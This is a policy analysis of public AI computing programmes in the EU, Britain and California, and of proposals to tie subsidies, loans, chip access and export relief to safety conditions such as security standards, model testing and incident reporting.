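Bidding for the large sites closed on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their national budgets, as its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains. Winners will have up to 18 months after signing to start operating. The European Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

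### Who may use a gigafactory

The public share of computing time is for researchers, public administrations and smaller companies, and the consortium can sell the rest to customers anywhere in the world. The operator must screen everyone who asks for access. A Public Governance Body must first approve any contract with a customer from outside the EU who might threaten European security or autonomy. This rule covers the whole site, including any capacity that an American cloud company rents and resells. The body will also regularly check what kinds of users a site has, and must approve any substantial change in the site's ownership.

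These rights are stronger than those the Commerce Department has over the factories it subsidises, where no published condition covers who uses the chips. But the screening covers only who the users are and which country controls them. A French start-up training a model that could help people make weapons would raise no concern about foreign control. The project must comply with the EU AI Act, but that law already applies to developers who sell their models in Europe, wherever they train them.

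The scoring of bids has the same emphasis. In the first part of the evaluation, a bidder can earn up to 10 of 100 technical points for sustainability and energy efficiency, and up to 60 of 100 impact points for contributing to European autonomy and related aims. This part gives no points for plans to test models for dangerous abilities. A later part gives up to 50 points for the number of chips. The tender comes closest to addressing AI safety in its most advanced tier of services, which should include safety guardrails and tools for checking compliance with the AI Act.

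### The proposed chip and cloud laws

Two bills now before the European Parliament and the member states would extend this effort to private data centres and chipmakers. The Cloud and AI Development Act aims to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity by 2035, from 12 gigawatts today, and to make governments less reliant on American providers, according to the Belfer Center (2026). Several European organisations support the proposal, while those calling it discriminatory are mostly non-European, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

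The second bill, the Chips Act 2.0, would revise a 2023 law that focused on building factories and did too little for advanced design, packaging, materials and demand. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) puts the EU's share of world chip production at less than 10 per cent. If the revision produced a European designer of AI chips, the US government would have less control over the supply, though the new company would be subject to governments that already regulate AI.

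Europe's AI gigafactories will use American chips for now. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to make chip supplies more predictable for the consortia, according to Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories*. EuroHPC JU only encourages bidders to consider European chips in the second phase. The programme therefore puts more compute under European law without weakening American control over the chip supply.

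### Britain's public supercomputers

Britain's AI Research Resource consists of Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,444 H100-class chips, and Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge. Together they formed the programme's first phase, which cost £300 million. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the UK government promises more than £1 billion to expand the resource from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030, and up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, due in 2027. In August 2026, the UK government's *AI Research Resource* (2026) still listed only Isambard-AI and Dawn.

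An exaFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP/s. The British figure makes the machines sound larger than they are, because the government is evidently counting simpler arithmetic than 16-bit operations. Isambard-AI's 21 exaFLOPS, divided among its 5,444 chips, is almost four times an H100's peak 16-bit speed per chip. If the government counts the same way for its 2030 target, that target is equivalent to roughly 110,000 H100s, or one large gigafactory.

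Universities, public bodies and companies can apply for time through a general track or calls on national research priorities. The roadmap favours ambitious projects with credible plans and does not require applicants to test their models for dangerous abilities. Start-ups backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That is about 2 per cent of the machine's annual capacity and a twentieth of what a training run of GPT-4's size would need.

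The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, has its own track with guaranteed computing time, and it decides how to use that time. The roadmap says AISI will use it to evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses, and analyse the risks of the most advanced ones. AI Tech Connect, a technology website, reports that the institute moved its research programme to Isambard-AI over the nine months after the machine's formal opening in July 2025. Having its own computing time means AISI does not have to borrow compute from the company whose model it is testing.

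The government has not said how large AISI's share is. When it invited applications for Isambard-AI in June 2025, it named four priorities: fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defence and national security (UK government, 2025). University safety researchers could have applied under the first, but had no reserved share.

### AI Growth Zones

Britain expects private companies to provide most of its compute. In its AI Growth Zones, the government helps developers build very large data centres that would otherwise not be feasible, mainly because of the power they need. In 2025 it forecast that the country would need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable capacity by 2030, three times what it had. Each main zone should be able to serve at least 500 megawatts by then, and at least one should exceed a gigawatt.

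By Sastry and colleagues' power figures, 500 megawatts could run about 400,000 H100s, not counting the power for cooling. That is nearly four times Britain's public computing target for 2030. The government wants the zones to have clean power, local jobs and trials of AI in public services. Its plan for them, like the current American programme for federal land, does not include testing the models that companies train there.

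### California's CalCompute

SB 53, California's AI safety law, also calls for a public cloud cluster named CalCompute, which would probably be part of the University of California. State officials and legislators would appoint a 14-member consortium to plan it, according to the text in the legal database Counsel Stack. The consortium would report by 1 January 2027, recommending who should use the cluster, who should govern it and how to pay for it. But this section of the law takes effect only if the state funds it.

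The state has not done so. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that officials left CalCompute out of the budget in May. An independent group then formed a consortium itself, with the approval of the Government Operations Agency. It includes researchers from seven universities and still plans to report by 1 January. The group has sought donations on the funding site Manifund. As of late 2026, CalCompute has no chips, public budget or users.

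CalCompute has the clearest safety purpose of the three programmes. On 16 November the agency recommended that independent researchers should be able to use it to test advanced AI systems, check safety measures and look for security risks. Developers would fund it through a surcharge on the fees they pay to independent organisations that verify their systems. The surcharge would tie the budget to the industry's size, but it would make verification more expensive, so it would work best if the law required developers to buy verification. Daniel Romo, who directs the consortium, supports the agency's recommendations but calls safety testing "a small aspect" of what communities want from public computing.

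### How large are the public machines?

The largest private AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, going by Epoch AI's comparison with Huawei's site at Horinger.

| Public computing | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalCompute | None | None | Unfunded |
| Isambard-AI | 5,444 | 0.5 per cent | Running |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 2 per cent | Running |
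| One large gigafactory | 100,000 | 8 per cent | Bids received, second phase unfunded |
| British target for 2030 | About 110,000 | 9 per cent | Planned |
| All seven gigafactories | 600,000 | About half | Second phase unfunded |

The percentages are rough because EuroHPC JU and Epoch AI convert newer chips into H100-equivalents differently. They also overstate how well the public machines will compare with private sites, which will keep growing while the gigafactories are being built.

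At 30 per cent of peak speed, Isambard-AI would need nearly two years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, and a large gigafactory would need about 39 days. The biggest runs of late 2026 may be around 80 times that size, which would occupy the gigafactory for more than eight years. Isambard-AI's yearly output would cost about $250 million at the rental price used in the $100 million estimate for repeating GPT-4's training. Anthropic spent that much on compute every two or three days in the third quarter of 2026.

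### Does public control give better oversight?

Public computing can give a government information that a factory grant cannot. The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, so it knows how many chips each project uses and for how long, and it can withdraw access from a project that breaks the rules. The BIS rule would have required American companies to report much less than this about their private clusters, and it never took effect.

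The European plan suggests that ownership matters less than the terms of the contract. The EU will not own the gigafactories, but its tender includes a right to monitor users and refuse some of them. By contrast, the Commerce Department has become a large shareholder in Intel without gaining any direct say over Intel's customers. A government that only buys computing time could also require users to report large training runs or test their models, provided it set those terms before the consortia signed.

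Terms on public computing would mostly bind universities and small companies. A user who dislikes the terms can rent from a private cloud if it has the money, and the developers with the most capable models have more compute of their own than any public machine could offer. The terms would matter more if a government helped one of those small companies reach the frontier. EuroHPC JU's consortia must try to provide a single undivided block of chips for exceptionally heavy public jobs, such as training a large model, when the authorities ask for it.

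### Sovereignty, racing and safety research

Critics can fairly object that these programmes are mainly about national advantage. EuroHPC JU's stated aim is "competitiveness and sovereignty", and the British roadmap has a section headed "A global race". In a letter from the KI Bundesverband (2026), German AI associations asked EuroHPC JU to reject consortia that non-European cloud companies dominate. Public money that lets more countries compete could also push the number of serious developers past a threshold. Above that threshold, in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources raise the risk of catastrophe.

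The public machines' small size weakens this objection. They would need years to repeat the leaders' largest training runs, so they cannot add much to a race. Public computing does lower prices, but mainly for people who could not otherwise afford to take part. The critics have a stronger case against the Growth Zones, whose private data centres could be large enough to make a difference to the race.

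Supporters reply that public computing widens access and funds work that companies neglect. An article in CalMatters (2025) argues that a public network would be free of pressure to put commercial interests first. The case for public computing is stronger for safety research than for training models. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat with a single GPU, and many experiments on models with published weights need at most a few thousand chips, so a machine far too small to compete in training can still be useful for studying how models fail.

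Public computing makes testers less dependent on companies for machine time, but it does not give them access to closed models. AISI can study a published model on Isambard-AI without the developer's help. To examine the internal workings of a leading commercial model, it needs the developer to share the weights.

These programmes' contribution to safety also depends on how many computing hours they reserve for it. EuroHPC JU reserves none in its tender, California has no hours to allocate, and Britain guarantees AISI an amount that it does not publish. The British government could disclose the share of Isambard-AI's compute that goes to safety, as Anthropic did for its research compute in one week of July.

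## Proposals to attach safety conditions to public support

President Biden's lease terms for federal land, which lasted six months, offered developers public support in return for work on AI risk. Researchers have proposed several similar exchanges, in which a government would offer money, permits, chips or computing time to firms that accept a safety condition. A safety condition is a duty concerning AI risk, such as protecting a model from theft, testing it or reporting accidents.

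### What makes a subsidy conditional

A condition requires the recipient to do something beyond what the subsidy already pays for. Mazzucato and Rodrik (2026), in *Industrial policy with conditionalities*, give the example of an export subsidy. It will raise exports, but it is conditional only if the exporters must also do something they would normally treat as an extra cost, such as training workers. By this definition, a loan for a data centre is unconditional if the borrower only has to build it.

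Mazzucato and Rodrik sort conditions by what behaviour the government wants to change, whether the terms are fixed or negotiable, how the government and the firm share losses and gains, and whether anyone can measure compliance. Nearly all safety conditions target the same behaviour, since they steer a firm's work towards a public goal. The proposals differ more in how a government would check compliance.

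They also suggest that a condition succeeds only if it gets a firm to do something it would not have done otherwise and the result is worth the public money. The evaluation clause in Biden's order would have had difficulty meeting the first test at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already agreed to evaluations.

Conditions that look fixed may still change. Julia Pamilih applied the same scheme to the CHIPS Act for Harvard's Kennedy School and classed many of its conditions as fixed, but Commerce has since rewritten several of them for firms that already held grants.

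### Security in return for power and permits

The best-developed American proposal comes from the Institute for Progress, which wants the government to create "Special Compute Zones" for AI clusters of at least five gigawatts. It argues that AI companies spend too little on security because they are racing each other, and a company that pays for protection against Chinese state hackers may fall behind rivals that don't. The companies most need electricity, so the government could help them get it and ask for better security in return.

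The Institute for Progress proposes that the government offer federal land, faster environmental reviews and loans for new power plants to data centre projects whose builders, operators and users meet named security standards. These include the strictest level of the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification for contractors and FedRAMP High, the cloud standard that Biden's Diffusion Framework also used. The institute acknowledges that existing standards would not stop the most sophisticated attackers, so it also wants intelligence agencies to help design the sites, screen staff and regularly attack the data centres to find weaknesses.

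Certification schemes already exist for several of these standards, so compliance would be fairly easy to check. The proposal cites the CHIPS Act's clawback as a precedent but sets no penalty of its own. It does recommend releasing energy loans in stages as projects reach milestones, and a government could make passing a security test one of those milestones.

Better security would help safety because a thief can strip the safeguards from a stolen model. But the security standards would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model itself. The Institute for Progress criticised Biden's order for its weak security terms and its clean power requirement. The institute's own list of security measures does not include an agreement to evaluate models for dangerous abilities.

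Others have proposed such zones on different terms. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wants an EU regulation that would require member states to set them up under common rules for data centres, energy and security. Common rules would keep member states from undercutting each other on security, as American states can with tax exemptions. C3 News Magazine, an advocacy outlet, wants zones on Energy Department land, with awards for reaching milestones in power generation. It would put speed above every other priority, which leaves little room for a demanding security condition.

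### Oversight functions in return for research money or export relief

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, has proposed paying for hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are security or oversight functions built into a chip or its firmware. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes three. The first is the location check that the Chip Security Act would allow. The second limits high-speed connections between chips, so that a foreign buyer could run models but could not connect enough chips to train a leading one. The third is a licence that the chip uses up as it computes. When it runs out, the chip slows down or stops.

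CNAS proposed that the government fund research on these functions through defence research programmes, NIST and the national semiconductor research centre. It wanted Natcast, the nonprofit that ran the centre, to announce a programme dedicated to them. Eight months later, the Commerce Department declared Natcast's award void.

CNAS also suggested a condition that needs no public money. The Commerce Department would publish a list of security and oversight functions and promise that new export restrictions would not apply to chips that had them. Chips without the functions would still be subject to new restrictions. Officials could examine a chip's design once instead of investigating every buyer. BIS had asked the industry for similar ideas in October 2023, when it considered exempting chips that could limit the training of large models.

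The promise is valuable only if chipmakers expect new restrictions and trust the government to honour the exemption. The promise would have had little value in 2025, when Washington was relaxing its controls. It is more attractive under the November 2026 rules, which require a licence for advanced chips sent to countries such as Malaysia, because Nvidia would gain from an exemption for chips whose location can be verified.

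CNAS warns that existing commercial mechanisms are not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, and that rushed designs could sacrifice security or usability. Research funding should therefore come before any requirement that depends on the stronger functions, though location checks are ready sooner.

### Tests and incident reports in return for chips or loans

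*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a much stricter exchange. Developers would notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share safety test results. Access to the newest AI chips could depend on taking part.

The penalty would be severe and would reach developers too rich to be swayed by a grant, so the scheme is closer to a licence than to a subsidy. It would be hard to apply to Google, which designs its own chips, unless the government could also restrict the supply from Google's foundry.

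Loans are a gentler way to require tests or incident reports. A borrower deals with its lender for years, and the lender can write a reporting duty into the contract and treat a breach as a default. A tax credit can carry a duty too, but officials do not negotiate it with each firm, so it has to be simple and specific enough for tax law, such as filing a report within 15 days of a serious incident.

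*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) suggests adapting the deposit on a returnable bottle. A developer would pay a deposit, or perhaps receive a loan for developing its model, and the money would come back with interest after a set period if the model had caused no safety issues. Suppose that extra testing cuts the chance of losing the deposit from 3 to 1 per cent. The developer gains from the testing if:

cost of testing < 0.02 × deposit

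A $500 million deposit would justify spending up to $10 million on the tests, while a $1 million penalty, California's maximum for a violation, would justify at most $20,000. The government would also already hold the deposit, so it would not have to collect from a company that a disaster had bankrupted.

But the deposit would give developers a reason to hide accidents. A company that reported a serious incident might lose $500 million, while one that hid it would get its money back with interest. It would be better for the government to take the deposit when a developer fails to report an incident, and leave liability for the harm to the courts. The government would also need another source of information about incidents, such as employees with legal protection or an outside evaluator inside the company.

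### Cheap compute in return for safety research

Jensen and colleagues treat a developer's freedom to move compute from safety to performance as moral hazard, in which the recipient of help changes behaviour that the helper cannot fully control.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion of research compute a year and uses 6 per cent of it for safety, the share Anthropic reported for one week in July. The government adds $500 million of compute and requires the developer to use it for safety. The developer can comply and move $500 million of its own safety compute to capability research. Safety research still gets $600 million, so the subsidy has in effect paid for capability research.

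Setting a minimum share for safety spending works better. If the developer must spend 10 per cent of its enlarged total on safety, safety research gets $1.05 billion, three-quarters more than before. Capability research gets $9.45 billion, slightly more than the original $9.4 billion, so the developer has little reason to refuse. If the required share were above about 10.5 per cent, the developer would have to give up some capability research and would want more in return. This assumes the developer does not respond to the subsidy by buying less compute itself.

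A newer model by Gan considers whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research, when a regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities can be delayed. If customers could use all the chips that capability research will eventually free, the model favours taking compute from customers at Gan's starting values. If the freed chips would be of little use to customers, some compute should come from capability research as well. In one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which favours taking compute from capability research in either case.

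Gan also finds that safety compute does more good early, because knowledge gained at the start reduces all later danger. In the model's main scenario, early safety work using compute diverted from serving customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The percentages depend on assumed levels of risk, but the result is a reason to require safety work at the start of a contract instead of only requiring an average level over its life. A contract could also specify which other use of compute must shrink to make room for safety work, so that the developer does not choose whichever suits it.

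A fixed share has little downside in Gan's model, even when nobody yet knows how safety research works, unless safety work also advances capability. That exception is important because safety and capability research overlap. A cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but it cannot easily tell whether a training experiment serves safety. Auditors would have to examine individual projects, and developers would have a strong incentive to label borderline ones as safety research.

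Developers face no penalty for breaking voluntary promises. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling very capable AI, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. Under a public contract, the government could at least stop supplying cheap compute to a developer that broke its promise.

| Proposal | Government offers | Firm's duty | Who checks | Penalty |
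|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special Compute Zones | Land, permits, power finance | Meet security standards | Certifiers, government testers | None named, though clawback is a precedent |
| Export relief | Exemption from new restrictions | Build oversight functions into chips | Commerce Department | Restrictions apply |
| Chip access | Newest AI chips | Give notice, report sites, share safety tests | Government | No new chips |
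| Deposit refund | Deposit back with interest, or a loan | Cause no safety issues | A governing body | Loss of the deposit |
| Safety-compute contract | Cheap compute | Spend a minimum share on safety | Auditors | Loss of the cheap compute |

### Scoring policies for safety content

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, measured how strongly 91 policy texts match five themes, including safety and industrial policy. After interviewing 24 experts, they settled on 31 descriptions of what a policy might contain, such as testing requirements or more computing capacity. They split each text into overlapping 200-word passages and used a language model to measure how close each passage was in meaning to each description. The closest passage set the text's score for that description. A text's score for each theme is a weighted average of these scores,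 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Text | Industrial policy | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order on federal land, January 2025 | 59.7 | 49.8 |
| Trump's order on permits, July 2025 | 53.2 | 41.4 |
| CHIPS and Science Act | 52.0 | 42.7 |
| Trump's order on state AI laws, December 2025 | 52.3 | 49.3 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 50.9 | 53.3 |
| EU AI Act | 44.4 | 58.1 |

Biden's order on federal land scored higher for both industrial policy and safety than any of the other 27 texts that Carvão and colleagues filed under industrial policy. This fits the order's requirements and suggests that a text can strongly support industry while giving safety plenty of attention.

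The scores cannot show whether a policy would make AI safer, because they measure which topics a text discusses, not its legal effect. Trump's December 2025 order directs officials to challenge state AI laws and withhold money from states that keep them. On safety, it scores within a point of Biden's order, presumably because it has to discuss the rules it opposes.

Most scores for individual descriptions fall between 40 and 65, partly because of how such language models measure similarity, so small differences mean little. The paper's text gives the EU AI Act a safety score of 61.4, but its table gives 58.1. Carvão and colleagues then classified 883 other American documents by theme and compared the results with those of two commercial AI models. The results differed mainly on whether a document belonged under safety or national security, so the method is least reliable on the distinction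 that matters most when judging a security condition.

### How much a subsidy can buy

A firm accepts a condition if the support is worth more to it than the condition costs. When the firm also needs the support to make a project profitable, only the remainder can pay for conditions:

room for conditions = value of support − amount needed to make the project worthwhile

If a factory costs $1 billion more to build and run in Arizona than in Taiwan, a $1.2 billion grant lets the government attach conditions that cost the company at most $200 million. If the company would have built in Arizona anyway, the conditions can cost it up to the full $1.2 billion. The government can therefore ask for the most in other conditions when the subsidy doesn't affect where a company builds, as long as it sets those conditions before paying.

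| Support | Value | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's grant | About $6.6 billion, or 4 per cent of a planned $165 billion | Foundry |
| Federal tax credit of 35 per cent | $35 billion per $100 billion of qualifying spending | Chip and memory makers |
| State sales-tax exemption at 6 per cent | About $200 million per 100,000 H100s | Data-centre operators |
| Earlier power for a one-gigawatt site | About $750 million per month saved | Data-centre operators |

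The last figure comes from the Institute for Progress's estimate that an H100 and its share of a data centre cost about $45,000, or $11,250 a year over four years. A gigawatt could power about 800,000 of them, so leaving them idle would waste $9 billion a year. A quicker connection saves less if the operator has not yet bought the chips. Electricity costs only about 5 per cent as much as the equipment, so developers would value a quick connection more than cheap power.

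These sums could easily pay for some safety conditions. BIS expected companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours or so a year complying with its proposed reporting rule, which would cost $1 million at $200 an hour. Monitoring is far more expensive. OpenAI's new system adds about a fifth to the compute needed for the work it monitors. For a company with a compute bill of $40 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, monitoring a tenth of its compute would cost $800 million a year. Monitoring all of it would cost $8 billion a year, more than TSMC's entire grant.

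The largest subsidy on the list, the federal tax credit, goes to chipmakers, but most of these duties suit the AI developers that train the models. A foundry could more usefully report how many AI chips it makes for each customer, which would cost it almost nothing compared with the credit. Congress would have to add this duty to the law. Because the credit covers only factories that companies begin building by the end of this month, a condition would have to wait for lawmakers to extend the credit.

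Private spending also limits the conditions the government can attach to its funding. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) counts more than $500 billion on the supply side of American compute in roughly the year after the July 2025 AI Action Plan. Microsoft alone planned to invest $80 billion in AI data centres in 2025, twice the CHIPS Act's fund for factories. Federal purchases are small by comparison. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate of $3.3 billion in AI-related federal contracts in 2022, which would pay for about a month of Anthropic's computing today.

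Governments have more leverage over the largest cloud companies when they offer things those companies cannot buy elsewhere, such as export licences, federal sites or earlier permits, and more leverage over smaller firms when they offer cash or computing time. Governments could attach a reporting requirement to almost any of these offers, but a promise to delay a leading model for months would probably cost its developer more than any subsidy now available would provide.

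### Too many conditions

The most common objection is that governments attach so many worthy aims to subsidies that firms give up or build too slowly. Mazzucato and Rodrik, who favour conditions, warn that "a shopping list of conditions" can stifle innovation. The CHIPS Act's childcare requirement drew this criticism. Biden's order on federal land combined model evaluation with requirements on clean power, wages, apprentices and purchases of American chips.

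The best evidence that conditions can slow projects comes from Europe. Schmitz's *Industrial Policy Conditionality* describes the EU's Important Projects of Common European Interest, which have given more than €37 billion to industries such as microelectronics and batteries since 2018. Approval has often taken four to five years, and 14 of the 27 member states have never taken part. Firms must often show that a project goes beyond the global state of the art. That rule could exclude TSMC, which is unlikely to want a European factory more advanced than its factories in Taiwan, because the world's dependence on those factories helps protect the island.

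Some firms also get around the rules by keeping their projects just below €50 million, the threshold at which the government can later reclaim money. Germany lets companies start building at their own risk before approval, but a company that can start without aid then has trouble proving that it needs any.

However, most of this burden comes from proving that the subsidy is necessary, which a security audit or an incident report does not require. The European record is a good reason to drop long economic reviews, but it provides less evidence about safety conditions.

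For uncertain technologies, Schmitz advises against demanding detailed proof of success in advance and recommends relying more on milestones and later evaluation. This approach suits AI testing because nobody knows which dangerous abilities the models of 2030 will have. A loan contract could require the borrower to give a public institute access for testing, and let the institute choose the tests each year.

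Peter Reid, also writing for the Kennedy School, describes another answer, letting firms choose from a menu of ways to comply. He notes there is little evidence yet on how well menus work. A menu would lower costs, but a careless firm would pick the weakest option, as an exporter could under the Chip Security Act by relying on a certificate. Each option would therefore have to meet the same minimum standard.

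Strict conditions can work when the target is simple. In the 1960s South Korea and Taiwan tied cheap credit and tax breaks to export targets, which officials could check against goods shipped. Governments have no comparable figure for a model's safety, so they would do better to start with conditions that an outsider can verify, such as whether a company filed its reports or gave evaluators access.

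Some critics would rather end the subsidies. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) recommends that cities and states repeal or limit tax incentives for data centres and oppose state "special economic zones". This is a sensible response to tax breaks that change neither where companies build nor how they behave. But a state that repeals its exemption can no longer offer it in return for a security audit. Repeal makes more sense if lawmakers are unlikely to ask for one.

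### Legal authority

Whether a government can impose a safety condition depends on the kind of support. Grants have carried cybersecurity terms before. The Institute for Progress notes that recipients of the 2009 Smart Grid Investment Grants had to write and follow cybersecurity plans, and that a later programme for electricity grids asked for similar standards. Officials could probably add a security plan to a loan for a data centre's power supply without much controversy. A requirement to test models for dangerous abilities has no such precedent, so a company might argue that the requirement is unrelated to the loan's purpose.

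The Institute for Progress wants to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president lend money to expand supplies needed for national defence, in some cases "without regard to the limitations of existing law". It suggests this clause might let officials shorten or skip environmental reviews, but acknowledges that projects under the Act have so far gone through those reviews and that federal regulations require them. If a court rejected this use of the clause, the developer would lose much of what it had received in return for better security.

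Under Trump's permitting order, a condition on which models a company could train might also expose the aid to a full environmental review. Reports and outside audits should carry less risk because they leave the company in charge of its project.

### Firms that refuse and governments that change their minds

Developers who care least about safety are the most likely to turn down conditional support, so a voluntary scheme could burden careful companies but not careless ones. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a subsidy for the more careful developer can reduce safety if its rival takes less care in order to keep up.

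A company can avoid a safety condition on public support by refusing the support. The best response is to offer something every major developer wants and impose the same terms on all of them. Faster access to power and relief from export controls come closest. A government could also require tests of all developers by law and use subsidies only to help them meet the cost. Where lawmakers can agree on such a law, it is better than a condition on support because companies cannot opt out. Subsidies are more useful where lawmakers cannot agree, or where a requirement is expensive enough that companies would otherwise resist it.

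Even accepted conditions may not last. Bulfone, Ergen and Maggor (2024) argue in *The political economy of conditionality and the new industrial policy* that whether subsidies carry conditions depends more on political coalitions and institutions than on technical design. The American record fits their argument. The CHIPS Act's limits on expansion in China had support from both parties in Congress and survived a change of president, while Biden's evaluation clause and many of the terms Commerce negotiated itself did not.

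Schmitz recommends starting with geopolitical conditions, which tend to have the broadest support, and adding others as the state learns to enforce them. For AI, this would mean starting with protection against theft and smuggling, then adding incident reports and model tests. However, governments might stop after the first step. Security rules alone would keep China from obtaining American models but would not stop American developers from releasing dangerous ones.

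If Congress extends the chip tax credit, it could go further and require recipients to report their output of AI chips by customer. Democrats will control both houses from January, and the requirement might attract Republican votes because the reports would help officials catch smugglers. President Trump would still have to sign the bill.
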